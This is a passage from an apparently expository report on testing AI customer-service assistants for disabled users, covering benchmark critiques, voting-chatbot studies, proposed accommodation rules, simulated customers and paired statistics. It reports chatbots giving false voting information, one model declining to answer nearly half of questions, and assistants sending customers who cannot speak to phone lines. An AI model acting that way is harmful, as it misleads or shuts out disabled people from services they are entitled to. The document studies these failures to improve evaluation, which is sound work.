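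The 5% threshold also looks doubtful. Panda and colleagues report that, for Llama-3.1-8B, 85% of disability answers counted as worse at a 1% threshold, 58% at 5%, 30% at 10% and 12% at 20%. Every example score from the judge is a whole number out of 10. On that scale, the smallest possible drop is at least 10%, so the first three thresholds should give the same result. The main results also give this model 45% at the 5% threshold, not 58%. The paper explains neither discrepancy.

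### Two rubrics for one comparison

A more basic problem with the judge's scores is that the judge marked the two halves of each pair against different criteria. For a neutral answer, the instructions described the judge as an expert in inclusive design and general user experience. For a disability answer, they described it as an expert in accessibility and required it to check for practical accommodations specific to the disability.

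This matters for questions where the disability is nearly irrelevant. A speech impairment has little to do with saving for emergencies, so the best answer about an emergency fund would be much the same in both versions. A judge following the accessibility rubric could easily mark that answer down for being generic. Each rubric also included a sample review to show the format, with a score of 8 out of 10 in the neutral rubric and 7 out of 10 in the disability rubric. Language models often copy the examples in their instructions, so the different sample scores may account for part of the gap.

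Panda and colleagues had three people score 1,200 of the answers, and the judge's scores closely matched theirs. But the human raters used the same two sets of instructions as the judge, so the match can't show whether the instructions were fair.

Every model was graded with the same two rubrics, so the rubrics alone can't explain why GPT-4o had a much larger gap than Claude. The differences between models are therefore more informative than the percentages themselves. But a small gap doesn't prove good service, because a model that answers everybody badly will also have one.

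The paper concludes that larger models are more accurate on disability questions but no better in tone. The evidence on accuracy is mixed. In the Qwen family, the share of disability answers judged worse fell from 57% for the smallest model to 31% for the third smallest, but was around 35% for the larger models. Llama-3.1-70B did slightly worse than the 8B version.

### What the sentiment scores measure

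Sentiment is a poor measure of how well an answer serves a disabled person. A word list that treats "loss" as negative will lower the score of a correct answer about hearing loss, which may partly explain why hearing had the largest sentiment gap, at 67%. Regard is a trained language classifier, and could have the same bias against disability words that researchers found in older models.

A more positive tone is not necessarily better either. *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* notes that overly idealised portrayals of disabled people can be harmful. A sentiment tool would probably have scored the compliment about a blind person's fashion sense well, but disabled raters objected strongly to it. A cheerful answer that ends with a phone number also does not help a customer who can't phone their bank.

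### The errors that remain

The strongest evidence in AccessEval is the answers it prints, because anyone can see what is wrong with them. When asked how film festivals could include filmmakers with vision impairments, Llama-3.1-8B suggested captions and sign language interpreters. For students with hearing impairments, it recommended audio descriptions and textbooks that work with a screen reader. When asked about credit cards for people with mental health disorders, it listed mental health programmes at several card companies, which the judge considered false, and a card from a mental health charity.

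In these answers, the model seems to have detected that the question was about disability and then given a general list of accessibility features, without selecting the ones that would help. An assistant that did this might, for example, offer large print to a customer who cannot speak.

As a simple remedy, Panda and colleagues added a list of suitable assistive technologies for vision, hearing and speech impairments to the model's instructions. They tested it on two small models in six subjects. The judge's average score for speech questions rose in nine of the 12 combinations of model and subject, by up to 0.64 points out of 10. For vision questions it fell slightly in eight of the 12, perhaps because the models already knew about screen readers and braille. A company that adds such a list should therefore test its effect on every group it covers.

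### Advice that leaves people out

When someone asks how to make a workplace accessible without naming a disability, the usefulness of the answer also depends on which disabilities the model covers. Dash, Bangera and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Who Gets Left Behind?* with 35 general questions, such as how public spaces or workplaces could include disabled people. They used the same nine categories as AccessEval, and the two papers share an author.

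The main score is the share of the nine categories that an answer addresses. An answer that covers mobility, hearing and mental health scores 0.33. Among 17 models, average scores ranged from 0.44 for Qwen2.5-1.5B to 0.64 for GPT-4.1, so the best model covered fewer than six categories on average.

The gaps varied widely by disability. GPT-4.1 addressed vision in 32 of its 35 answers, mobility in 31 and speech in only nine. No model addressed speech in more than 12 answers. Dash and colleagues also rated each answer's detail from 0 to 3. GPT-4.1 scored 3 for vision in 12 answers and for speech in one. Results for genetic and developmental conditions, such as Down syndrome, were about as poor as those for speech.

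AccessEval also found that answers degraded most for speech disabilities. The two benchmarks measure different things, so their agreement is some evidence that these models had less knowledge of speech disabilities than of blindness or wheelchair use. A bank manager who asked one of these models how to make the disputes phone line accessible could easily have received advice that never mentioned customers who can't speak.

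The coverage score depends on what an answer mentions, not on whether its advice is correct. Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.58, higher than the much larger Llama-3.1-8B at 0.51. GPT-4.1 came first, but it also wrote the questions and judged the answers, which may have helped it. A second judge mostly agreed with GPT-4.1's coverage ratings, though (kappa of 0.71).

Dash and colleagues capped each answer at 512 tokens, or somewhere under 400 words, which leaves about 40 words for each of the nine categories. The cap may help explain why explicitly telling four models to cover all nine raised their scores by only 0.03 to 0.05, the equivalent of less than half a category. Removing it would probably improve the scores, but longer answers are also a barrier for people who listen through a screen reader or tire easily.

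### Voting with a disability

Questions with a checkable answer avoid many of these problems. *Generating Confusion* (Linzer, Aboulafia and Harper, 2024), a report from the US policy organisation Center for Democracy and Technology, tests what chatbots tell disabled people about voting. On 18 July 2024 the researchers put 77 questions to Mixtral 8x7B, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B. Disability rights groups commented on the questions beforehand. Most questions named a state because voting rules differ so much between US states.

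At least one election expert and one expert on disability rights and technology reviewed every answer. They checked whether each one contained false information, left out something important, buried the answer in a long reply or avoided the question. They excluded a final set of questions that imitated people trying to misuse the models.

Sixty-one percent of the answers had at least one of these faults, and more than a third contained false information. The reviewers judged that a quarter of the answers could discourage or prevent someone from voting. Answers about voting over the internet, which 13 states allowed for some disabled voters, were among the worst, with 41% containing false information. The models did much better on questions about getting help to fill in or return a ballot.

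One question came from a voter in St Louis who could not get from the car park into the polling place and asked whether someone could bring out a ballot and take it back in. Claude and GPT-4 replied that this would be illegal "ballot harvesting", a loaded term for collecting other people's postal votes. They had confused it with curbside voting, in which poll workers bring the ballot to the voter. Other answers overstated what was allowed. GPT-4 listed all 50 states as allowing curbside voting, when only 27 and Washington, DC, allowed or required it. A voter who believed that could arrive on election day and be unable to vote.

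Some answers were misleading even though they were accurate about the law. At least 24 said that polling places must be accessible but did not warn that many are not. A voter who uses a wheelchair needs to know this in time to request a postal vote.

Gemini had the lowest rate of false information, at 26%, but it gave no substantive answer 49% of the time. Linzer and colleagues count these non-answers as a fault, but accept that a refusal can be safer than a guess if it sends the voter to a reliable source. The same trade-off applies to a bank's assistant, which can avoid every error by transferring every difficult customer.

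Outright discrimination was extremely rare, and many answers explicitly supported disability rights. The failures were factual errors, so the sentiment tools in AccessEval would have flagged little in these answers.

The study has no matching set of questions without a disability mentioned, so it can't show whether disabled voters got worse answers than other voters. The only available comparison is a rough one with a February 2024 investigation by the AI Democracy Projects, which Linzer and colleagues cite. It found that about half of five chatbots' answers to general election questions were inaccurate and 40% were harmful. Those figures are higher than the ones for disabled voters, but the questions and definitions were different. The chatbots of 2024 may have served everyone badly.

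There seems to have been no later round, and the models have improved a great deal since. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026), a US study, found factual errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's AI search answers to common voter questions in autumn 2025, and none in early 2026. The second round covered only three states, and correct answers were often incomplete. ChatGPT mentioned the state's official election website in 39% of its answers.

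*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a report from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, used a stricter test and found more problems. It put voters' questions to six newer models in June 2026, in ten states where rules had changed or were in dispute. Of the English answers, 71% were accurate and complete, and 12% were outdated or wrong. GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% accurate and complete. Across all six models, only 55% of the Spanish answers were accurate and complete.

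That comparison between languages is a paired test with a clear result. Every question appears in both languages with the same correct answer, and the reviewers applied one set of criteria, then rechecked the pairs with the largest differences side by side. Nobody seems to have run the same kind of test for disability. None of the study's English questions mentions a disability, although several cover matters that disabled voters need to know about, such as whether someone else can return a ballot. The 2024 error rates are too old to describe current models, but the new rates can't replace them, because rules on accessible voting are more obscure than registration deadlines and current models may well get them wrong more often.

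### Tests that score harm

In Microsoft's DisaBench, Kim and colleagues also used pairs, but they matched harmless prompts with hostile ones across seven areas of life. They used 12 categories of harm developed with disabled people and specialists in attacking models. The pairs show whether a hostile user can get worse answers out of a model, but not whether mentioning a disability makes an ordinary answer worse. Kim and colleagues conclude that standard safety tests catch obvious failures but miss subtle ones that only people with the relevant expertise recognise.

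A model judge may also miss these harms. *ABLEIST* (2025) scores texts about hiring for eight kinds of harm to disabled people. In one trial, a model judge given no examples agreed with the correct label 82% of the time on tokenism but only 66% of the time on infantilisation, which means treating an adult like a child.

Paired answers are easier to score when the output is a decision. Dash and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kamruzzaman and Kim, which found that hiring systems built on language models tended to rank candidates lower if they disclosed a disability. No judge is needed to detect a lower rank, or a dispute that an assistant opened for one customer but not the other.

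### What a single question leaves out

Most of these questions are about disabled people but are worded as if someone else were asking. AccessEval prints 11 different disability questions as examples, and only three are written from the point of view of someone with the disability. The others come from people such as teachers, parents and festival organisers. In *Who Gets Left Behind?*, Dash and colleagues deliberately avoided personal questions, such as how to manage one's own vision impairment, in favour of general ones about design and policy. A high score on either benchmark suggests that a model knows something about accessibility, but it doesn't establish that the model will use that knowledge when a customer writes that they can't hear.

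The voting questions come closer to testing accommodation, because some are from voters who describe their own situation. But the reviewers scored the information in the answer, and a deaf voter and a hearing voter who ask about postal votes need the same deadline. The study did not test whether the model would avoid suggesting that the deaf voter phone the election office.

Another difficulty is that AccessEval's formula treats a change in the answer mainly as a sign of bias, but in customer service the answer often has to change. Suppose two customers want to dispute a card payment, and one of them cannot speak. If the assistant gives both the same phone number, a comparison of tone or accuracy would show no gap. If it gives the number to the customer who can speak and opens a written dispute for the other, the replies are very different, but both customers get what they need. A test of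 accommodation therefore has to compare what each customer managed to do.

A single exchange also can't test whether a model remembers a disability mentioned earlier. The person with muscular dystrophy whom Taheri and colleagues interviewed had told the assistant all about the condition well before it suggested a walk. If a benchmark had put the condition and the complaint in the same question, the assistant might well have answered sensibly. A single question also can't show whether an assistant makes a customer explain their need twice, or whether it keeps its messages short after the first reply. Panda and colleagues acknowledge that models may behave differently over a longer conversation, and de la Fuente and colleagues make the same point about their own study.

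AccessEval also instructed the models only to be a helpful assistant. They had no tool for opening a dispute and no company rule requiring a phone call. Many of the failures in the ombudsman's files came from a rule like that.

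## Turning an accessibility audit into test conversations

To test for failures like these, an evaluator has to write a scenario with a company that has such a rule and a customer who has an access need and a task to finish. Accessibility auditors already have agreed methods for choosing what to test, deciding what counts as a fault and retesting after repairs, and each method has a counterpart in conversation tests.

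| Part of the audit | Part of the evaluation | For the customer who cannot speak |
|---|---|---|
| Success criterion | Written rule | If the customer cannot use the phone, every later step is possible in text |
| Sample of pages | Sample of tasks | Dispute a card payment, from the first message until the dispute is on the account |
| Assistive technology | Channel and pace limits | Text only, at 12 words a minute |
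| Severity rating | Weight | A phone-only route weighs most, because it ends the task |
| Retest after repairs | Repeated run after each update | The same conversation again when the bank changes the model, its instructions or its tools |

An auditor samples views of a product, but an evaluator has to combine customers' tasks with their access needs and the ways those needs come up. Ten tasks, six needs and three ways of raising them make 180 conversations. Adding the ten tasks for a customer with no access need makes 190, and running them all against both the model and the deployed service makes 380. The evaluator shouldn't sample needs in proportion to how common they are, because a need that affects one customer in a thousand would then almost never come up.

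An evaluator can replace the auditor's random sample with a few dozen anonymised conversations from the company's records, and read them to find any tasks or needs missing from the list.

Channel and pace limits describe how the customer can use the service, so they don't depend on a diagnosis. A man recovering from throat surgery and a woman with ALS who uses a communication device may both need text, but only she needs extra time to write it.

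The evaluator should set the weights before the first run so that the results can't influence them. The tests need to be repeated more often than audits usually are, because companies change their assistants often. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes using simulated customers to check customer service agents before release. The versions it lists differ in model, tools and instructions, and a change to any of these could undo an accommodation that worked the week before.

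### Writing the rules

A rule about an assistant's behavior can take the same form as W3C's accessibility rules, with a condition and an expected result. These five rules are based on failures that customers, regulators or testers have described.

| Condition | Expected result | Failure behind the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The customer says they cannot use the phone | Every later step is possible in text, including identity checks | Barclaycard kept asking a man who could not speak to call |
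| Someone says they are passing on the customer's messages | The assistant continues, with the same identity checks as for anyone else | Customers alleged that Wells Fargo refused relay calls and, later, a caregiver's help |
| The customer states something they cannot do | No later reply asks or advises them to do it | A chatbot told a woman with no digital access to log into online banking |
| A customer who has stated a need is transferred to staff | The customer does not have to state it again, and the adviser acts on it | A Lloyds adviser with access to a record of a man's need told him to call |
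| A caller falls silent | The agent gives a warning and time to answer before it ends the call | Aqua's staff allegedly hung up on a relay user several times |

The last rule needs a number before anyone can apply it. WCAG's minimum warning of 20 seconds could be a starting point, but it may be too short on a relay call, where the operator has to type the warning and then read the reply aloud.

Two assessors could reach different verdicts even on the first rule, which looks simple. An assistant that opens a written dispute should fail if the fraud team then insists on a call, because the rule covers every later step. An assistant that mentions the phone number next to a working text route should pass. Offering a relay service is harder to judge. The ombudsman thought TSB should have considered one, but the Santander customer declined one. An evaluator could reasonably assume that relay counts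 only if the customer accepts it, and should write that down with the rule. A few sample replies that pass, fail or fall outside the rule will settle most other disagreements.

An assessor also has to know when a rule starts to apply. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models the same tasks with different simulated users, each played by a language model. It scored an assistant on a need only if the user had expressed it and the assistant had then had a chance to respond. Otherwise, an assistant would fail for giving out a phone number before the customer had mentioned any difficulty with phones.

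The expected result should be what the customer asked for, even when that differs from what usually counts as success. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) took 74 tasks for agents that operate a web browser and had simulated people request them in their own words. Average completion across nine models fell from 0.689 to 0.441. But in 11.2% of the cases that lost points, the user had asked the agent to stop and the automatic checker counted the stop as a failure. A bank's test could make the same mistake by failing an assistant that drafts a dispute but doesn't send it because the customer wants her sister to read it first.

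Li and colleagues also recorded whether the user raised each requirement, whether the agent engaged with it and whether the agent met it. The same labels would help in evaluating accommodation. An assistant that carries on as if the customer had never mentioned the phone has probably failed to recognise the need, while one that apologises and then gives out the number has recognised the need but not accommodated it.

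Completing the task and meeting the user's need require separate scoring rules. In Deng and colleagues' customer service conversations, the models scored highest on task completion with self-doubting customers, averaging 78.7 out of 100, but lowest on meeting those customers' needs, at 37.1. These customers wanted the assistant to check a fact they were unsure of against their records, and it could complete their request without doing so.

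Rules that reward only remembering a need would encourage assistants to mention it constantly, like the assistant that added advice about bottle caps to every bedtime reminder. Two of the people Taheri and colleagues interviewed thought an assistant should bring up earlier information only when it was relevant. For a bank, that could mean mentioning the need only when it changes what the assistant offers.

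### How an access need comes up

A customer may state an access need outright, show it indirectly or never mention it.

Taheri and colleagues recommend that when a customer states a need, the assistant acknowledge it and act on it for as long as it applies. One sentence, such as "We can do all of this in writing," is enough. The assistant has no reason to ask for a diagnosis, because the dispute is the same whether the customer has had a throat operation or a stroke. It also should not demand proof, because someone who falsely claims to be unable to phone gains only the chance to write instead, and the usual identity checks still protect the account.

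Some customers will volunteer a diagnosis anyway, often as shorthand for what they can't do. The assistant shouldn't assume too much from it, because people with the same condition differ. For example, a customer with dysarthria, which impairs speech, may still prefer to phone.

Many needs arise only because of something the assistant proposes. One interview participant with hearing loss had never mentioned it to an AI assistant because they always typed. If a bank's chatbot told that person to ring the disputes team, they would have an access need. Some test customers should therefore mention difficulty with phone calls only after the assistant suggests one. Deng and colleagues started every version of a task from the same opening question and first reply, in customer service and four other subjects. A paired test built that way would show what changed once the customer mentioned the need.

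Indirect signs are harder to handle. A customer might mention an operation, ask for a reply without asterisks, or take four minutes to write each message. An assistant can easily misread these signs. Taheri and colleagues interviewed someone who does research for clients and whose assistant began to treat details about a client as facts about the researcher. Similarly, the person typing to a bank's assistant may be the customer's carer.

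Taheri and colleagues suggest that an assistant show the user any disability it has inferred and let them correct it, but only two participants had noticed such inferences. In customer service it seems better not to name a disability. If a customer mentions a throat operation, the assistant can say that they can make the claim by chat or phone. If a customer writes slowly, it can simply allow more time. An assistant should fail the test if it ignores such signs or names a condition the customer hasn't mentioned.

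When the customer never mentions the need, the assistant should rely on good defaults, which means telling everyone about the written route as well as the phone line, keeping time limits generous and making it easy to reach a person. Taheri and colleagues advise against asking users about disability. Asking every customer whether they would rather continue by text or by phone is safer, because the answer doesn't reveal the reason for their preference.

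Current models may be much better at granting requests than at finding out what people leave unsaid. In Deng and colleagues' health conversations, GPT-6 Sol scored 98.5 out of 100 for meeting the needs that users expressed, but 41.0 for covering the questions a consultation should include. In the browser tests, only 24% of the agents' 609 clarifying questions concerned something the user had left out. Neither study defined its groups of users by disability, so this is only indirect evidence about accommodation.

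### What Canada's standard asks of organisations

CAN-ASC-6.2:2025, the Canadian standard that defines an equivalent alternative, covers much of the same ground as these rules, but its requirements apply to organisations. According to a note by the law firm Baker Botts, *Canada Releases Accessibility Standard for Artificial Intelligence*, no Canadian authority can enforce the standard, though its obligations are unusually broad and specific.

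Clause 10 requires AI systems and their outputs to be accessible and, at a minimum, to meet Canada's edition of the European standard for accessible technology. This covers tools for staff as well as customers, so that disabled people can help to build, buy and oversee AI systems.

Clause 11, on equitable treatment, requires an organisation to make a system's accuracy, reliability and robustness comparable for disabled people and others, and to report results for disabled people separately. The organisation must also consider small harms that add up. An evaluator who gives no weight to minor annoyances would miss their effect on a customer who meets one in every conversation.

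Clause 12 sets out the processes that should produce these results. Before using a system that affects disabled people, an organisation must have disabled people or their organisations test its accessibility, and pay them fairly. Neutral experts must check accessibility and equity before the organisation buys a system. While the system is in use, the organisation must keep a public register of harms and reported barriers, and offer disabled people a human alternative. If the system no longer meets the accessibility or equity criteria, the organisation must stop using it until it fixes the problem. Clause 13 requires education and training in AI to be accessible and to involve disabled people in its design.

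The standard's most distinctive idea is that disabled people are often statistical outliers. A system trained on data about many people learns what is usual, so its conclusions are least reliable for people far from the average. The standard calls the resulting harm statistical discrimination and distinguishes it from ordinary bias in data, because including disabled people in the right proportion does not remove it. For example, a collection of calls for training speech recognition with the right share of people with severe dysarthria would still contain very few of them, and they would sound different from one another.

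For this reason, the standard says that organisations must not subject disabled people to AI-assisted decisions without their informed consent and an equivalent alternative. If an assistant only gives out a phone number, the result for a customer who cannot speak is the same as a refusal, even though the company might argue that the assistant made no decision.

The committee that wrote the standard emphasised process and outcomes over technical precision because, as Accessibility Standards Canada explains, disabled people's needs and the uses of AI vary too much and change too fast for precise specifications. This is a good reason, since a national rule that fixed how long voice agents must wait would not suit every caller and might be obsolete within a year.

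Such requirements can be hard to test. An assessor can check that a bank paid disabled testers and kept a register, but the standard gives no margin for deciding whether a system performs comparably for disabled customers. If 84% of them finish a task and 90% of other customers do, two assessors could disagree about whether that is comparable. A bank could also follow every process while its assistant kept sending people to the phone line. According to the standard, precise, testable specifications best support compliance, and more precise technical guidance will follow.

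A single company can supply much of the missing precision in written rules, because it knows which tasks its customers bring and which channels it offers. A bank that agreed its rules and pass marks with disabled people would also know when it had to stop using the assistant.

### Who plays the customer

Simulated users can hold hundreds of conversations overnight and repeat them after every update. At 15 minutes each, the 380 conversations would take people 95 hours, which is more than a bank could reasonably ask of disabled testers every time somebody edits the assistant's instructions.

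Simulated users are easier to serve than real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customer in a standard set of 165 customer service tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, wrote in too uniform a style and showed little realistic frustration, so assistants succeeded more often with them than with people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, also concludes that simulated users are unreliable substitutes.

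Simulated users also rarely give up. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that evaluators usually fix the simulated customer's goal in advance, so the customer can't decide to abandon it. The resulting distortion was concentrated among customers who in reality did not buy. When testing accommodation, evaluators most need to find the users who would give up.

Models are worse still at imitating a disability that affects what a person perceives. Chen (2026), in *Telling Is Not Seeing*, compared simulated people with measurements of real ones. In one test, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol had to read sentences as 56 people with low vision would. The models' instructions stated each person's diagnosis, contrast sensitivity and the smallest letters they could identify on an eye chart. Many people with damage to the centre of the retina can identify single letters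 but can't read sentences of the same size. The models mostly stopped reading at the stated letter size, and none predicted people's limits better than a baseline that assumed everyone could read sentences down to that size.

Chen also told 14 models that they had blurred vision. At the heaviest blur, people could only guess what was in a photo, but the models still named 84 to 98% of the objects correctly. When the models received blurred photos instead, all did worse, and seven lost about as much accuracy as people did.

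Differences between groups also disappeared in simulation. In one study, all 19 deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers preferred two-line subtitles to three-line ones, compared with 14 of 27 hearing English speakers. The simulated viewers all preferred two lines, whether or not they were supposed to be deaf.

Some of these groups were small, and reading subtitles is very different from disputing a payment. A model can easily write that it can't use the phone, which may be enough to test the first rule. It is much less able to show whether a long reply is exhausting to hear through a screen reader.

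Models also get the tone wrong when they write as disabled people. *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* compared Reddit posts by disabled people with social media posts that three older models wrote as disabled people. The models' posts were idealised and often moved from challenge to growth to acceptance, while the real people wrote more about their difficulties. No disabled people assessed the posts, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation. A simulated customer written in that style would probably be too patient to reveal much about a bad chatbot. Simulated people can also be stereotypes. *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas* (2025) documents this, based on the judgment of caregivers and specialists.

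Some critics object to imitating disabled people even when the imitation is accurate. *A11y-CUA Dataset* (2026) cites earlier criticism that disability simulations trivialise disabled people's experience and exclude them from design. *NeuroDivSim* (2026) cites research in which such exercises lowered people's opinion of what disabled people can do. Its tool uses a model to help designers examine their assumptions, and does not treat the model's output as evidence of what neurodivergent people experience. Exclusion is probably the greatest practical risk, because a company that can simulate a deaf customer has an excuse not to pay deaf people to test its product.

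A simulated user that only exchanges text with the assistant also doesn't use the chat window. *ScreenAudit* (2025) notes that a language model can guess how an interface will respond to people with different abilities but can't by itself test the interface with a screen reader, eye tracking or a switch. Some agents can operate screen readers, but *InterA11y* (2026) reports that one built for mobile apps raised false alarms and did not run tasks reliably.

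Disabled testers can find barriers that nobody thought to write a rule about, but their results are hard to reproduce. If a tester finishes a task in May and fails it in June, the assistant may have got worse, or the tester may have been tired. A panel of six also can't represent everyone, and professional testers know workarounds that most customers don't.

It is probably best for disabled people to write and check the rules, test the live service before launch and after major changes, and review a sample of the simulated conversations. Simulated users can then do the reruns. Disabled people should also supply the customers' wording. When Chen gave models ten of a person's actual choices about subtitles, the models predicted that person's other 20 choices better than they did from a description of the person.

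The blur test suggests building a customer's limits into the test software as another precaution. If the instructions only say that the customer types slowly, the model's messages will still arrive within seconds. Software that delays each message to match 12 words a minute would take two and a half minutes to deliver 30 words, long enough to reveal that the chat closes after two minutes of silence. The software can also end the conversation after as many failed attempts as disabled testers say they would tolerate.

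Deng and colleagues had a model check whether their simulated users kept to their roles and facts. Across the five subjects where they used this check, an average of 95.7% of conversations passed. They acknowledge that passing doesn't establish that the simulated users behaved like people.

### The model alone and the deployed service

The evaluator should run each conversation against both the model alone and the deployed service. In the first run, the model gets brief instructions to act as a bank's assistant and mock tools, including one that opens a dispute from the chat. In the second, the same customer uses the bank's real assistant through a test account.

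If the model opens the dispute when tested alone but the bank's assistant gives out the phone number, the likely cause is something the bank added or left out. The evaluator can find it by giving the model the bank's instructions, tools and transfer rules one at a time. If the failure appears with the instructions, the bank may only need to rewrite a sentence. If it appears when the evaluator replaces the mock tool for written disputes with the bank's real tools, the bank has to build a way to file disputes in writing, and a better model won't help.

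If the model fails but the service passes, the bank's setup is compensating for the model. The bank's instructions may tell the assistant to offer text, or a fixed menu may handle disputes before they reach the model. The customer is well served for now, but the accommodation could disappear if someone shortens the instructions.

When both fail, the evaluator can try other models with the same instructions. In one customer service case from Deng and colleagues, 17 of the 20 models correctly restored a customer's service but then transferred the customer to a manager, although the policy required them to close the case. An error that so many models share may come from the wording of the policy or the test. If only one model makes the error, replacing that model is a reasonable fix.

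A difference between two single runs may also be chance, so each comparison needs several runs.

Only the test of the deployed service can include what happens after the assistant hands a customer over to an adviser, and it works best if the advisers don't know which customers are testers. If the assistant correctly passes on the customer's accessibility need but the adviser still asks the customer to call, the bank has to train its staff or change what they are allowed to do.

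## Scoring the test conversations

The test conversations produce several hundred transcripts and a record of what happened on each test account. The evaluator can use five measures to turn these into results a bank can act on.

| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Completion gap | The share of customers without the access need who finish, minus the share with it |
| Extra effort | Additional turns, minutes and words for the customer with the need, in pairs where both finish |
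| Repeats | How often the customer has to state the need again |
| Usable handoffs | The share of transfers after which the customer can carry on by a route they can use |
| Unwanted changes | Options that disappear, or replies that talk down, only when the customer has the need |

The evaluator should judge completion from the bank's records. Deng and colleagues did not count an escalation that an assistant had promised but never entered. Publishing both groups' completion rates alongside the gap also helps, because a service that fails 70% of the customers in each group has a gap of zero.

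For customers who type slowly, the number of words they have to write is a better measure of effort than the number of turns. If the assistant's questions require 60 extra words, typing them takes five minutes at 12 words a minute and half an hour at two. The comparison covers only pairs in which both customers finish, so it leaves out anyone who gave up because the effort was too much. An update that stops the slowest customers from finishing could therefore seem to reduce effort.

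Paid testers can report effort that transcripts don't show. In the questionnaire from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, people report how much time and effort it took to answer the assistant's clarifying questions. The questionnaire also distinguishes tasks that simply failed from tasks that a policy prevented, where the assistant clearly explained why.

The number of times users have to repeat themselves is worth counting because repetition is associated with bad experiences. In the Lending Standards Board's study, testers needed several attempts to be understood in 78% of the webchats they rated very poor, compared with 5% of those they rated excellent.

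A handoff should count as usable only once an adviser has replied on a channel the customer can use, without asking them to explain their need again. Unnecessary transfers are a separate fault. When customers in Deng and colleagues' tests asked why a problem had occurred, assistants passed 31% of their already approved requests to a manager, compared with 3.8% for customers with no particular traits. If mentioning a disability had the same effect, disabled customers would wait for staff while others got an answer at once.

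To find missing options, the evaluator lists what the assistant offered in each conversation in a pair. Suppose it offers one customer a dispute, a card freeze and a replacement card, but offers the customer who cannot speak only the dispute. It has left out two options for no reason. Leaving out the phone line would be fine, since that customer has ruled it out.

Scoring only task completion would miss many unmet needs. In 6,632 of the conversations Deng and colleagues checked for needs, the customer service assistant completed the task, but in 41% of those it left a critical need unmet. None of those customers had an access need, so the percentage may differ for disabled customers.

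### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An evaluator runs 200 pairs of test conversations with a bank's assistant, all about a disputed card payment. Each pair has its own shop, amount and reason for the dispute, and the two conversations in a pair differ only in the access need. Forty pairs cover each of five needs: the customer cannot speak, types slowly, uses a screen reader, needs short and plain replies, or relies on a helper to pass on messages.

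| | Succeeds with the need | Fails with the need | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds without the need | 130 | 40 | 170 |
| Fails without the need | 8 | 22 | 30 |
| Total | 138 | 62 | 200 |

Completion is 170 out of 200 without the need (85%) and 138 out of 200 with it (69%), a gap of 16 points.

To work out how precise that is, the evaluator gives each pair a score of +1 if only the customer without the need succeeded, −1 if only the customer with the need did, and 0 if the two results were the same. The average score is (40 − 8) / 200 = 0.16, which is the gap. The variance is the average of the squared scores minus the square of the average:

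48/200 − 0.16² = 0.2144

The standard deviation is the square root of that variance, 0.463. Dividing it by the square root of the number of pairs gives a standard error of 0.0327, or 3.3 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gap, from about 10 to 22 points. Treating the two halves as unrelated samples would give a wider interval, about 8 to 24 points.

McNemar's test asks whether chance could explain the gap. It ignores the 152 pairs with matching results. If the access need made no difference, the other 48 would be equally likely to go either way, so about 24 should favour each side. The statistic is

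(40 − 8)² / (40 + 8) = 21.3

Anything above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. A value of 21.3 would occur by chance about four times in a million.

The test needs both the 40 pairs that got worse and the 8 that got better, whereas AccessEval's headline formula counted only those that got worse. The 8 probably include some cases where the assistant did better on one run by chance. Running the half without the need a second time would show how common that is, but would take another 200 conversations.

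These calculations assume that the pairs are independent. If the evaluator had run ten scripts 20 times each, the true interval would probably be wider. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) shows that this matters for published rankings of models. On one well-known benchmark, the data could not reliably separate neighbouring models in four of the nine comparisons within the top ten. That rose to six once the calculation allowed for questions on the same subject being related.

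### When one group cannot get through at all

The 16-point gap could mean that all five needs cost customers a little. The same totals could also come from this:

| Customers | Pairs | Succeed without the need | Succeed with the need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot speak | 40 | 34 (85%) | 0 (0%) |
| The other four needs combined | 160 | 136 (85%) | 138 (86%) |

Here four of the five groups together do slightly better than customers with no access need, but none of the customers who cannot speak manage to dispute a payment. The gap, the interval and McNemar's statistic are the same as before. A smaller group would be even easier to miss. If only ten of the 200 pairs involved customers who cannot speak, blocking all of them would lower overall completion by about four points, which a bank might well attribute to noise.

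So the evaluator should report every need separately.

### A mean score or a pass rule

A mean score can also hide a barrier within a single conversation. Suppose the evaluator gives one mark each for recognising the need, being polite, giving correct information, checking identity properly and opening the dispute. An assistant scores 80% if it does the first four but then tells a customer who cannot speak that they must phone the disputes team.

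Deng and colleagues scored each conversation in two ways. The first was a score out of 100, based on whether each need was satisfied (1), partly satisfied (0.5) or not satisfied (0). The second was pass or fail, and a conversation passed only if the assistant met every critical need. In customer service, Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 80.2 on the first measure but passed only 65.9% of conversations. Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 71.0 and passed 50.5%.

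Accessibility audits apply a stricter rule to the worst faults. Under WCAG, for example, a keyboard trap fails the whole page. The equivalent rule for conversations would fail the system for any blocking fault, meaning that a customer stated a need, followed the assistant's directions and still had no usable way to finish.

Almost every assistant that uses a language model would fail this rule if it were applied literally, because the same model can give different answers to the same message. If an assistant blocks a customer in 1% of conversations, a test of 200 conversations has an 87% chance of including at least one block, while a test of 20 has an 18% chance. A company could therefore improve its chance of passing by testing fewer conversations.

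The evaluator can fix this by running each blocked conversation ten more times and treating the fault as systematic if it recurs at least twice. A fault that occurs 1% of the time would meet that test less than 0.5% of the time, while one that occurs half the time would meet it 99% of the time. In the worked example, this would take at most 620 extra conversations. Rarer faults still matter to the people who encounter them, so the bank should also set a maximum rate for them. Even if none of 40 conversations is blocked, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 7%, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes 299 conversations without a block.

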